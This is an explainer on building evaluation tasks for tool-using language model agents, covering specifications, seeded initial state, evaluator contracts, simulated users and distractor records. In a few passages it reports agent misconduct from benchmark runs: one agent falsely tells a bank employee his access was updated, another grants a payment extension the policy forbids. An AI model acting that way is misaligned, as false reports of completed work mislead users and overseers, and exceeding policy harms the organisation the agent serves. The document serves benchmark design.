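# Designing evaluation tasks for tool-using language model agents: task specifications, seeded initial state and evaluator contracts

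## What an agent task consists of

A tool-using agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling programs known as tools and reading what they return, until it stops. With the right tools, it can search a calendar, send email, edit a task board or copy a file. Researchers measure how well agents do such work with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with an automatic check for success. A quiz task consists of a question and its answer, but an agent that changes a calendar also needs a calendar to change. The task's author therefore has to build one, fill it with appointments, and decide beforehand which changes will count as success.

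Take an ordinary office request. The clock in a simulated workplace reads Monday 14 September 2026, 09:00, and a user gives the agent this instruction:

> Move Wednesday's design review with Priya to the first hour on Thursday when we're both free. Email her the new time, change the due date on the review's board card to Thursday, and copy the agenda into the Atlas folder.

A colleague in the same office could probably act on this request at once, but the agent first has to find out the time, Priya's address and where the agenda is, because the request doesn't include them.

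### How an agent runs

The model can only request that the meeting be moved, by outputting a tool's name and arguments in a structured format. Other software then runs the operation and passes the result back into the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. Engineers call the software around the model the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call or a message for the user. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model responds with a message, though that message may be a question, in which case the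 user's reply starts another round. Anthropic lists other reasons for stopping, including a refusal and reaching the output length limit, so a run can stop before the task is finished.

Each result can supply something that the next call needs. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) gives a very small calendar example, a request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The tool that updates an event requires the event's identifier, which the user has not given, so the agent must search for the event first. The design review needs a longer chain of calls, because the agent must read two calendars to work out the new time before it can write to Priya.

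*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on business work, and includes an example of a complete run. A simulated customer of a fictional shop asks to join its paid membership scheme. The agent (here GPT-5.4) asks for an email address, finds the customer in the shop's records and the helpdesk, and looks for an existing membership. The lookup returns an error because the customer has no membership, and the agent correctly continues. It opens a support ticket, upgrades the account, marks the ticket as solved and tells the customer that the benefits are active. Three of its seven tool calls change records. The run's trajectory is the ordered record of all its messages, tool calls and results.

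### Why the reply is not the answer

For a question with one answer, the evaluator (the program, model or person that gives a verdict on a finished run) compares the reply with an answer key. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes more than its message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish the message from the outcome. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

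An agent's closing message can misreport what the agent did. In one run that Li and colleagues report, a bank employee who can read an internal application asks for permission to write to it. The agent tries to grant the permission, but the tool returns an error because the employee already has access of some kind. The agent should have revoked the old access and then granted the new. It does neither, but tells the employee that it has updated his access. An evaluator that checked only the closing message would pass this run.

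Checking that the tools worked would not be enough either. In another of their runs, an insurance customer asks for more time to pay. The company's policy allows two extensions in twelve months. The agent looks up the account history, which already shows two, and grants a third anyway. Every call that changes a record succeeds, and the agent's closing message accurately says that it has extended the deadline and that the account now shows three extensions in twelve months.

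The task author also cannot write down one correct sequence of calls and compare the agent's calls against it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a test that requires four calls in a fixed order. The test would fail an agent that opened the support ticket first or repeated a lookup after a temporary fault, even if the agent left the records exactly right. In the design review task, the agent can update the board card before or after it copies the agenda. However, it would matter a great deal if the agent also cancelled someone else's Thursday meeting to free up the hour, and an answer key that listed only the four requested results would miss that.

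Checking records can also miss errors in the agent's final message. The ThinkingBox benchmark has 507 tasks, and only 30 of them check that message. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes and then misdescribes them to the user can still pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and accept it so that the verdict does not depend on another model's judgement. That choice is defensible for a refund. It would be odd for the design review, where part of the job is to tell Priya the correct time, although the evaluator can at least inspect the email to her as a record.

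### The parts and their notation

Li and colleagues write a task as

$$x = (b_0, g, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C})$$

The letters are easiest to follow on a concrete case. In the one that Microsoft uses, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room.

| Symbol | Part | In the quiet-room task | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | Initial state of the records | A booking with no special requests; an open support ticket | Whatever its tool calls return |
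| $g$ | User goal | The opening request, plus a booking reference and the details of the preference | The opening request; the other facts only if it asks |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | Tools | Operations on bookings, tickets, customer records and payments | Names, descriptions and argument formats |
| $\mathcal{U}$ | Simulated user | A second language model that plays the guest | The guest's messages |
| $\mathcal{C}$ | Hidden checks | The booking and the ticket match the expected records; the reply mentions that the room is subject to availability | Nothing |

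When the run ends, the software extracts the side effects $e$, meaning the lasting changes that the agent made. Each check $c_i$ then looks at the final state $s_T$, the side effects and, where the task calls for it, the agent's reply within the trajectory $\rho$. It returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is the product:

$$V(x,\rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho)$$

One zero makes the product zero, so the agent fails the whole task if it moves the design review, updates the card and copies the agenda but never emails Priya.

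The five letters leave out the rules the agent must follow. In ThinkingBox, each business area has a written policy of 945 to 3,684 words, which the agent receives with the current time before the user's first message. The policy can change what the right result is. For example, one customer asks only for the status of a ticket about a missing parcel, but the policy requires the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, so an agent that only reports the correct status fails. Li and colleagues include policy and clock as a sixth item in their list of what reviewers inspect in each task.

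*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a task differently, into $(q, E_0, G, R, V)$. Its tasks run on real calendar, email, notes and file applications, with no simulated user. The agent starts with the prompt $q$ and the initial environment $E_0$, which includes the tools. The evaluator keeps the target state $G$, the scoring rubric $R$ and the verification program $V$, which Li and colleagues combine in $\mathcal{C}$. This split is useful in practice because it keeps the task author's intended result separate from the code that checks for it.

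The simulated user in ThinkingBox also has limited information. It can see the private facts of its task and the text of the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls or the checks, and it has no tools of its own. Some benchmarks enforce secrecy automatically. In the coding tasks of *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), a program scans the agent's working directory for the grading code and the reference output before the run starts, and aborts the run if it finds either.

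An agent should be able to tell what the requirements are even if it cannot see the checks. Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear from the task description. It cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which found that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while its tests looked for the script at one particular path. An agent could then fail through no fault of its own. The agent moving the design review does not need to see the expected hour, but it must be able to work it out from the request, the rules and the calendars.

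### Specification, seeded state and contract

The task specification is everything that defines a task: the request, the rules, the tools, the initial state, any simulated user, and the evaluator contract. As Li and colleagues write, "A natural-language request alone is not a complete test specification."

The seeded initial state is the records, files and clock setting that the task author places in the environment before the agent starts, identical on every run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) builds its initial states from templates inside replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and states the condition as $S_0^{(i)} = S_0^{(j)}$ for any two runs $i$ and $j$ of a task. If a meeting created in one run remained in the next, the first free hour on Thursday might differ between them, and nobody could tell whether the agent or the leftover meeting had caused a different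 result.

The evaluator contract states explicitly what the evaluator requires, what it forbids, what it ignores, and which evidence it reads. The prompt can be as loose as real requests are, but the contract is written for the evaluator and has to settle what the prompt leaves open. For example, each task in *UniClawBench* (2026) has a hidden file, part of which restates the public prompt with the exact output paths filled in and hard requirements separated from soft ones. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the hidden file lists a target, an expected outcome and the evidence needed to verify it for each item on a checklist.

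The quiet-room task shows why this precision matters. The checks Microsoft published require the booking to contain the phrase "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". In a run that Li and colleagues published for a booking with the same reference number, the agent recorded only "quiet room" and passed. The two texts may well describe different versions of the task, or Microsoft may have simplified the code for its readers. Either way, the same record would pass under one contract and fail under the other, and it is impossible to tell from the opening request which contract applies.

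The contract also differs from the evaluator's code. In Agent-Diff, a task author writes assertions with four fields: the kind of change (added, deleted or updated), the type of record, conditions on its contents, and the expected number of such changes. The author doesn't write database queries, because a general program compares the assertions with the changes it finds. *GroundEval* (2026) also keeps a machine-readable contract separate from the scoring logic, so that the same contract can be reused with new models and prompts. Its software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person then corrects the draft. That review looks essential, since a draft based on one run could easily turn incidental details of that run into requirements. The separation also helps when a correct run fails, because a wrong requirement in the contract needs a different fix from an error in the code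 that applies it.

Papers use the word "contract" in several ways. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) generates evaluator programs automatically. Its benchmark contract covers only the evidence, which on one benchmark consists of the list of messages and the database before and after the run. The agent that writes the evaluator must work out the requirements from the task and the policy. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) instead emphasizes the facts, relations and outcome that define a task. An evaluator needs both evidence and requirements, because it cannot check a requirement without relevant evidence, and a database snapshot does not show which rows should have changed.

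The design review task can be graded only when all three parts are complete. The specification must state whether "the first hour" means a slot that starts on the hour or any free sixty minutes, when the working day begins, and whether the agent may email Priya without asking the user first. It must also include a tool that can read Priya's calendar. The seeded initial state must contain a review with Priya on Wednesday 16 September, calendars with a shared free hour on Thursday 17 September, a board card that the agent can connect with the review, an agenda file, and an Atlas folder to copy it into. The evaluator contract must give the earliest shared free hour as the review's new time and 17 September as the card's due date. It must require an email to Priya with the right time and a copy of the agenda in the folder, with the original still in place. It must also state whether deleting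 the review and creating a new one counts as moving it, list differences to ignore, such as the wording of the email and the time the card was last saved, and forbid changes to anyone else's meetings.

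## The request, the rules and what the agent must find out

The design review request omits several facts that the agent must find. Such omissions are normal in office work, and finding the missing facts is much of what an agent benchmark tests. The task author must make sure that each fact is somewhere the agent can reach.

### Four places for a requirement

A requirement can sit in the request, in a policy document, in the environment's records, or in the answers of a simulated user. For example, the request gives the review's new day, Thursday, and the calendars show the free hours. A rule that no meeting starts before 09:00 belongs in a policy, because it applies to every meeting and the user is unlikely to think of mentioning it. If there are two Atlas folders, perhaps only the user knows which one to use.

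*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer service tasks, includes one that draws on all four. A simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Her private instructions are to prefer whichever saves more money and to find out what she would save either way. The shop's records contain the prices. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions both savings (54.04 and 41.64).

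Some of τ-bench's rules are built into the tools. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy text. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. An agent can learn the built-in rules from the tool's errors, but it has to read the policy to find the other rules and apply them correctly.

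This difference affects how much an unclear policy lowers scores. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audits two domains in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Both policies contained clauses that could reasonably be read in several ways, but only the airline scores suffered. The paper attributes this to agents resolving ambiguities inconsistently once a policy becomes too complex for the tools to enforce. The audit also found that repairing tasks one at a time leaves the unclear clause in place and can produce expected answers that contradict each other. Correcting the policy settles the clause's meaning for every task.

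Even the request can be among the records the agent has to read. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) does not tell the agent which task to carry out. The agent reads an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, and works out what the employee owes to whom. The design review might then begin as one chat message among many. Before any agent runs, an automatic check confirms that each request states what its correct outcome depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update.

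### Hard tasks and unfair tasks

Priya's address is in the company directory, and an agent that never looks there has failed at something the task should test. But if the evaluator contract expects the agenda in a subfolder called "Reviews", and no request, rule, record or answer mentions that subfolder, even a perfect agent could only guess. Having to find information makes a task hard, but the task is unfair if nobody has supplied that information, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure.

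*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rubric for distinguishing agent errors from task faults. The agent is at fault if it overlooks a requirement that the prompt clearly states, or lacks a standard technique that the prompt reasonably assumes. The task is at fault if the prompt has several reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, "even if the reference solution makes the intended interpretation obvious". The last clause matters because task authors know their own solutions and so tend to find their own prompts clear.

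Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, test by experiment whether a gap matters. They start with tasks on which agents already do reasonably well. A language model picks out pieces of information in the prompt and deletes one or two, and agents then attempt the shortened version several times. The label depends on how many attempts succeed and how many different end states they produce:

| Successes | Different end states | Label |
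|---|---|---|
| None | Several | Outcome-critical: agents cannot do without the information |
| None | One | New task, if a judge model finds that the agents did what the shortened prompt asked |
| Some | Several | Divergent: agents fill the gap in different ways |
| Some | One | Benign: agents reliably infer the information |

The "new task" label covers cases such as a request for all users aged 18 to 34 that has been shortened to a request for all users. The shortened request is valid, but the original answer no longer fits it. Of 233 shortened prompts from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. These proportions do not apply to careless omissions in general, because the method favours removing details that look both critical and hard to guess.

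The labels also depend on which agents made the attempts. If every attempt fails, the missing fact may be absent from the environment, or it may be in a file that none of these agents opened. A task author has to look through the records to find out which.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how different gaps in a task's specification affect the score. Each of its 48 tasks has seven versions. One is complete, and in each of the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The evaluator graded every run against the complete specification, including requirements that the agent never saw. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs.

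Gaps in the goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens per run, possibly because they spent longer comparing sources. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The agents did the work but broke rules that were unclear or unstated. The researchers estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have rescued some unfinished work but left most of the violations. An unstated rule is therefore a particularly bad gap in a benchmark, because it makes the agent look reckless when it fails.

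### One correct outcome

An author can avoid many of these problems by choosing only tasks with one correct result. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) did this for office work in *WorkBench*. Their simulated workplace has five databases, covering a calendar, email, website statistics, customer records and a project board. They wrote 69 task templates by hand, each with three phrasings and with blanks for details such as names and dates. For example, one phrasing is a plain request to cancel all future meetings with someone, and another is the same request preceded by an explanation that the person is leaving the company. A program then filled in the blanks to make ten tasks per template, or 690 in total.

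Each template also has a function that computes the correct result from the databases. In one of the harder templates, the agent must schedule a meeting at the earliest free time tomorrow if page views fell by more than 10% in the past week, and otherwise send a reassuring email. The function checks the page views and works out the one set of changes that should appear in the databases. The author does not have to work out ten answers by hand, but a mistake in the function could make all ten wrong.

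Whether a task has only one correct answer also depends on the rules in the agent's prompt. WorkBench's prompt gives the date and time and adds, "Meetings must not start before 9am or end after 6pm." Without that rule, the earliest free time tomorrow would usually be midnight. The rule also means that another task, which asks for an event on December 8 "at 3:30", can only mean 3:30pm.

Yao and colleagues wanted unique results too, but using a simulated user made them harder to guarantee. If the instructions don't mention a payment method, the user may name one card in one run and another in the next, so the final records differ. The researchers wrote each instruction, ran an agent, read the trajectory and revised the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with few or no successes.

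Requiring a single correct outcome excludes a good deal of office work. WorkBench's example tasks dictate the text of an email, often down to the subject line, so they do not test whether an agent can write a tactful one. The agent never has to choose between two equally suitable slots or decide which of three problems deserves a meeting. Styles and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out multi-turn conversations and tasks that only look something up. In ThinkingBox, two years later, Li and colleagues allow conversation but still accept only tasks with a single correct final state, which rules out workflows that have several defensible resolutions. A high score on either benchmark is evidence that an agent can carry out instructions that have one correct result, but much weaker evidence that it can handle work that requires judgement.

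*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* recommends accepting several outcomes where a policy is truly unclear. A task author can also require a unique answer only for the fields that matter. In the design review, those include the hour but not the wording of the email.

### Calls, identifiers and ambiguity

Pysklo and colleagues label each of Agent-Diff's 224 tasks along five dimensions. Two cover which operations a task needs and whether it involves one kind of record or several. The other three concern how much the agent has to find out.

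*Task horizon* is the smallest number of calls to a service that could complete the task. An agent that explores or makes mistakes will need more. The researchers drew target lengths at random, making each length about 26% less likely than the length one call shorter. After they discarded and edited tasks, task horizons ranged from 1 to 24 calls and averaged 5.3.

*Information availability* records whether the prompt supplies the identifiers that the calls require, such as a file's number. The prompt supplies them in 77 tasks. In the other 147 they are implicit, and the agent must search for them. Identifiers are implicit in 42 of the 48 tasks for Box, a file store, but in only 23 of the 59 for Slack. A gap between a model's Box and Slack scores may therefore reflect its ability to search as well as its knowledge of each service.

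*Ambiguity* is the degree to which the prompt leaves the exact target open. Pysklo and colleagues rate it low in 101 tasks, medium in 103 and high in 20. Language models wrote clear prompts, and human reviewers then deliberately made some of them less clear by removing identifiers, introducing typing errors or adding similar records to the initial state. The reviewers also checked that an agent could still discover every identifier it needed, which keeps an implicit task fair.

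A calendar task shows how the availability of information differs from ambiguity. The user asks the agent to find when a colleague, Oleksandra, is free on Saturday evening and to create an event at that time. Her free time is implicit in the request, so the agent must look it up. Whether the request is also ambiguous depends on the seeded calendar. If she has two free slots, the evaluator contract has to accept either one.

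The design review needs at least nine calls, assuming that one search of the user's calendar covers both days and that the invitation contains Priya's address. The agent must find the review, read Priya's calendar, edit the event, send the email, find the card, edit the card, find the agenda, find the folder, and copy the file. The request doesn't state any of the identifiers. The number of calls also depends on the tools, since a single call that returned both the meeting and the card would shorten the task without changing the request.

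### Facts that only the user has

Sometimes neither the policy nor the records contain a fact the agent needs, and it has to ask the user. In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues fix the opening request word for word, and the simulated user should disclose the remaining facts only when the agent asks. For the membership upgrade described earlier, those facts are the customer's name, her email address and her reasons for wanting to join.

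GPT-5.4-mini plays the user for every agent, with at most ten replies after the opening. Its instructions are to copy names, numbers and dates exactly, to answer only the current question, to say "I don't know" when it has none of the facts requested, and to decline to do the agent's work. It must answer only the current question because, if the customer volunteered her email address, the run would no longer test whether the agent asks for it.

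Prompted models do not always behave this way, so the researchers audited 19,390 of the simulated user's replies for invented facts. They selected 1,000 pairs of a task and a repetition number, 200 from each business area, and took the matching conversations from 15 sets of runs, each with a different agent. Of the resulting 15,000 conversations, 9,157 contained the audited replies. In the other 5,843, the simulated user said nothing beyond the scripted opening.

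A reply counted as ungrounded if it contradicted the evidence or made an unsupported claim that mattered, such as one that could change which record the agent selects. The evidence was the user's private facts and all earlier messages in the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 labelled every reply separately. Their labels differed on 500 replies, and up to five rounds of debate resolved all but 57.

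In the final labels, 18,106 replies (93.38%) were grounded and 1,227 (6.33%) were ungrounded. Two people then checked 60 replies of each kind without seeing the models' labels. Both agreed with all 60 grounded labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the ungrounded labels and the other only 30. Perhaps half of the replies labelled ungrounded, or about 3% of the total, were real faults. The true figure could be higher, because finding no errors in 60 replies labelled grounded is still compatible with an error rate of about 6% among all replies with that label.

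The rate of flagged replies varied widely between agents. The judges flagged 0.39% of replies to Qwen3.6-27B and 23.88% of replies to GPT-5.2, although nobody checked these separate rates by hand. The simulated user was the same throughout, so the difference presumably comes from how the agents ask. An agent that requests details missing from the script gives the user more opportunities to invent them. Some agents therefore receive less reliable information than others, even from the same simulated user. This could distort a comparison, because an agent can fail by acting on an order number that the user invented. About one in ten of the 9,157 conversations contained at least one flagged reply.

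The audit did not check whether the user gave away facts before the agent asked for them. Doing so would undermine the split between opening and hidden facts more directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks and found that the simulated users gave more information up front and objected less when a conversation went wrong.

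Simulated users can also lower an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. Compared with these human-user results, agents tested with simulated users scored too low on the difficult tasks and too high on the moderately difficult ones.

A simulated user's ability to follow a script is separate from its resemblance to a real person. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores only script-following, and rates the simulated user independently of the agent. A benchmark author needs at least this check. Claims about real customers also require tests with people, as Li and colleagues' design suggests, because their simulated user is not designed to misremember a date, change its mind or lose patience.

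### Requests to refuse or clarify

The agent should not carry out every request as stated. In one τ-bench task, a traveller wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent should decline the change and suggest cancelling and booking again. The specification for such a task needs a rule that the agent can read, a list of the records that must not change, and a statement of what the agent must still do for the user, such as give an explanation or pass a ticket to a supervisor. Unchanged records alone are weak evidence of a correct refusal, since an agent that did nothing would also leave them unchanged.

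In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent should turn to the user when a request is infeasible, is underspecified or needs confirmation. Each task includes a set of questions that the agent might ask, with the user's answers. In one task, the user wants to send a friend a workout note but has two, a plan and a page of motivation. The user's prepared answer is to send the motivation note, and the checks test whether its contents were emailed to the right person. On those checks alone, an agent that picked a note at random would pass half the time. A task author who wants to test whether the agent asks must either have the contract check for the question or include enough candidates that guessing would rarely succeed.

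Confirmation raises a similar problem. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit consent and still pass, because the final records are correct. If a contract requires consent, the evaluator must check the conversation as well as the database.

Agents differ widely in how readily they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models from late 2025 a tool for questioning the user and ran each for 100 sessions on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An agent can complete some underspecified tasks without help, so the ideal rate is below 100%.

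Asking a question can help a lot when the fact really is missing. Pu and colleagues removed two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had been able to solve. The model then solved 38.7% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when it could not ask questions, and 80.6% when it could. Their simulated user answered only questions about the missing information and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement. The specification should also state whether needless questions count against the agent. In ThinkingBox, they do not if the final result is right.

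### The gaps in the design review

In the running example, the name "Priya" is clear if the directory lists only one Priya. If it lists two, the agent can check who is on the invitation to Wednesday's review, which makes the task harder but still fair. If both have a design review with the user that day, only the user can say which review to move. The task author must then either provide a simulated user who knows or remove one of the meetings.

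The start of the working day is unspecified, and adding a sentence to the policy, like the one in WorkBench, would fix this. The policy should also specify whether meetings must start on the hour. If both people are free from 10:30 to 12:00, the first available hour starts at 11:00 under that rule and at 10:30 without it.

"Move" could mean editing the existing event or deleting it and creating another. The result looks much the same on the calendar, but a new event has a new identifier and may lose the guests' replies. If the contract requires the old identifier, an agent that recreates the event fails for breaking a rule it was never given. The task author can accept both methods, but adding the rule to the policy is simpler.

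The request settles two other points. The user asked for a copy of the agenda, so an agent that moves the file has made a mistake. The user also asked the agent to email Priya, so it doesn't need further permission.

One case remains, in which Thursday has no shared free hour. The seeded calendars will contain one, but the policy should cover the possibility anyway, because an agent that misreads a calendar may believe that it has met this case. Three additions to the policy are enough:

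> Meetings start on the hour, no earlier than 09:00, and end by 17:00. To reschedule a meeting, edit the existing event. If no time fits, or if a name matches more than one person or file and the records don't show which one is meant, change nothing and ask the user.

The user's wording can stay exactly as it is.

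## Building and resetting the initial state

The agent now has a policy for rescheduling meetings, but the correct new time could be 09:00 or 16:00, depending on what the calendars contain. The task author determines their contents by writing the seeded initial state, or seed. The seed also affects how hard the task is, because it determines how many records the agent has to search and how many of them look right.

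### What a seed contains

In WorkBench, Styles and colleagues filled the five databases with 300 calendar events, 500 emails, 500 website visits, 200 customers and 300 project tasks. Every task starts from these 1,800 records.

The records refer to one another. For example, Fatima Khan is listed under the same email address as a guest in the calendar and as the owner of a task on the project board. Without such links, an agent could not carry out a request that spans two tools, such as checking whether a colleague has overdue tasks and emailing him if so.

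WorkBench's requests usually give only a colleague's first name, so the agent has to look up the email address. GPT-4, the best model in the original tests, sometimes guessed instead. In one run it forwarded an email to an invented address for Fatima at a placeholder domain, which failed because her seeded address includes her surname and the company's domain. If the addresses in a seed follow an obvious pattern, an agent can guess them and pass without searching.

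People in the seeded state also need permissions. In AutoBuddy, Chen and colleagues give each simulated employee a dated employment history and derive access rights from it. In the design review example, the user must be allowed to edit the meeting and to see when Priya is busy. If either permission is missing, an agent that acts correctly will get an error it cannot fix.

Past records in the initial state can determine a task's correct outcome. One WorkBench task asks the agent to schedule a catch-up with Akira if the user hasn't met him in the last seven days. The calendar shows a recent meeting, so the agent should change nothing. If that event were deleted from the initial state, the agent should schedule a new meeting.

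The same task shows why the clock must be fixed. WorkBench's prompt always gives the time as 00:00 on Thursday 30 November 2023. If the date followed the real calendar, the meeting with Akira would be more than seven days old within a week, and the expected outcome would be wrong even though no record had changed. The tools must use the same clock as the prompt. If the prompt gives a September date but the calendar software reads a December date from its server, a tool that lists upcoming events will leave out the design review.

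The number of records in the initial state can change what a task tests. In WorkBench (Styles et al.), a calendar search returns at most five events. An agent asked to cancel all of a user's future meetings with someone can find four meetings with one search, but has to search again if there are six. In such cases, GPT-4 sometimes cancelled only some of the meetings. WorkBench acknowledges that its results may overestimate what agents can do, because a real inbox may hold tens of thousands of emails, many of them spam, very long or full of errors.

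### Distractors

A seed can also make a task hard by including records that closely resemble the right one. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses such distractors heavily. Its tasks run across simulated versions of 47 business applications and draw on the workflows of customers of Zapier, an automation company.

In one task, the user asks the agent to create a project task from the latest unread email in which the facilities team describes a fire drill. The user also tells it to check a spreadsheet of email rules first. The inbox contains 30 unrelated emails and six plausible ones:

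| Email | Why it is right or wrong |
|---|---|
| Facilities, 26 January | Already read |
| Facilities, 28 January, 09:15 | Right |
| Facilities, 28 January, 10:00 | About a safety audit |
| Maintenance, 28 January, 11:00 | From another team |
| Facilities, 29 January, 08:00 | Marked as a draft, which the rules exclude |
| Facilities, 29 January, 09:00 | Marked as superseded, which the rules also exclude |

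An agent that takes the newest email picks the superseded one, and an agent that searches for "fire drill" without checking the sender may pick the email from maintenance. Only one email meets every condition, so the task still has a single correct answer.

The wrong emails would also lead to project tasks with different names. If the agent creates a "March Preview" task, it has used the draft. The evaluator checks separately for each of four such names, so the author can see from a failed run which condition the agent ignored.

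Distractors need to be written as carefully as the correct record. Another of Shepard and Salimans's tasks concerns two meetings that clash at 14:00 UTC. One distractor is a sales call that starts at 19:00 UTC. Its description gives the time as "2:00 PM PST", but 2 PM Pacific time in February is 22:00 UTC. The distractor still works because neither time is 14:00 UTC. But a later task that asked the agent to move something to the hour after the sales call would have two defensible answers.

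In Shepard and Salimans's results, published in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of the tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 1.5%. Haiku passed 97% of a separate set of simple workflows without distractors. Distractors probably explain part of the gap between Haiku's two scores, but the simple workflows also had more explicit instructions. Low scores were to be expected because Shepard and Salimans had looked for features that current models handled poorly and used them to harden tasks that were too easy.

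A low score could also mean that the tasks are impossible. To test this possibility, agents were given hints about which operations to call and where the values might come from, but not the values themselves. With these hints, even small models such as Haiku passed about 80% to 100% of the tasks. The agents must have found the values in the records, so the seeds are largely complete. The test is weaker evidence that an agent without hints could tell which of two similar records to use.

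Models differ in which distractors mislead them. Chen and colleagues gave every email, chat message, calendar entry and file a hidden label recording whether it contained an open request, a finished one, a request to a colleague or only background. Across three runs each of 17 models, agents listed 1,663 tasks that the user did not owe anyone. About 60% of these were requests the user had already answered, 28% were requests to a colleague, and 13% came from background material. Grok 4.7 listed 68 finished requests per run but only two requests to a colleague, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 71 requests to a colleague. A workspace with no finished requests would have made Grok look far more reliable than it is.

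### The design review's records

The seed for the design review needs two people called Priya and some similar cards and files:

| Place | Seeded records |
|---|---|
| Clock | Monday 14 September 2026, 09:00, London time |
| Directory | Priya Nair, Finance; Priya Shah, Design |
| Calendar, Wednesday 16 September | Design review, 14:00 to 15:00; organiser: the user; guest: Priya Shah; note: "We only have an hour, so let's use the short agenda." |
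| Calendar, Thursday 17 September | The user is busy 09:00 to 10:00, Priya Shah 10:00 to 11:00, and Priya Nair 10:00 to 12:00 |
| Board | "Design review", due 19 August, done; "Design review", due 16 September, open |
| Files | "Design review agenda (full)", edited 11 September; "Design review agenda (short)", edited 9 September; an empty Atlas folder |

The earliest start the policy allows is 09:00, but the user is busy then and the invited Priya is busy at 10:00. All three people are free for the rest of Thursday, so the review moves to 11:00. The invitation shows which Priya to email and which agenda to copy. The open card is the right one because it has the same date as the meeting.

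Each distractor leaves evidence of the shortcut that it catches:

| Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|
| Check only Priya Shah's calendar | The review moves to 09:00, when the user is busy |
| Check only the user's calendar | The review moves to 10:00, when Priya Shah is busy |
| Use the first Priya in the directory | The review moves to 12:00, and the email goes to Priya Nair |
| Update the first card that the search returns | The finished August card gets a new due date |
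| Copy the newest agenda | The full agenda ends up in the Atlas folder |

Priya Nair isn't coming to the meeting, but her calendar must show her as busy at 10:00. If she were free then, an agent that used her calendar would choose the same hour as an agent that never looked at any Priya's calendar, and the task author could not tell from the time alone which mistake the agent had made. The directory must also list Nair before Shah, and the board must return the August card first. Otherwise, an agent that always takes the first result will be right by luck.

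One wrong record in the initial state can cause a correct answer to be marked as a failure. Suppose the calendar database stores times in UTC, but the author enters Priya Shah's meeting, which starts at 10:00 London time, as 10:00. London is an hour ahead of UTC in September, so the agent sees a meeting from 11:00 to 12:00. The first shared free hour is now 10:00, but the evaluator contract still requires 11:00, so a careful agent that moves the review to 10:00 fails.

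The author has to correct the record. Correcting the contract instead would make that agent pass, but an agent that never checks Priya's calendar would also pass, because the user's own first free hour is 10:00 as well.

Other mistakes would make the task impossible or too easy. If both cards were open and had no due date, the agent could not tell them apart. The policy would then require it to ask the user, but without a simulated user nobody would answer. If the Atlas folder already contained the short agenda, the folder would look right even if the agent copied nothing. And if the invitation listed Priya Nair, a correct agent would choose 12:00 and email her, failing both checks.

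### Writing seeds by hand, by model or by generator

People can write a small seed like this one by hand, but the work grows with the number of tasks. For *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten experts built 127 tasks with help from language models, and each task still took three to five hours of expert work. The tasks run on tools such as Notion, GitHub and a file system, and they start from 38 initial states, so each state serves three or four tasks on average. These states include popular Notion templates and code repositories with realistic development histories.

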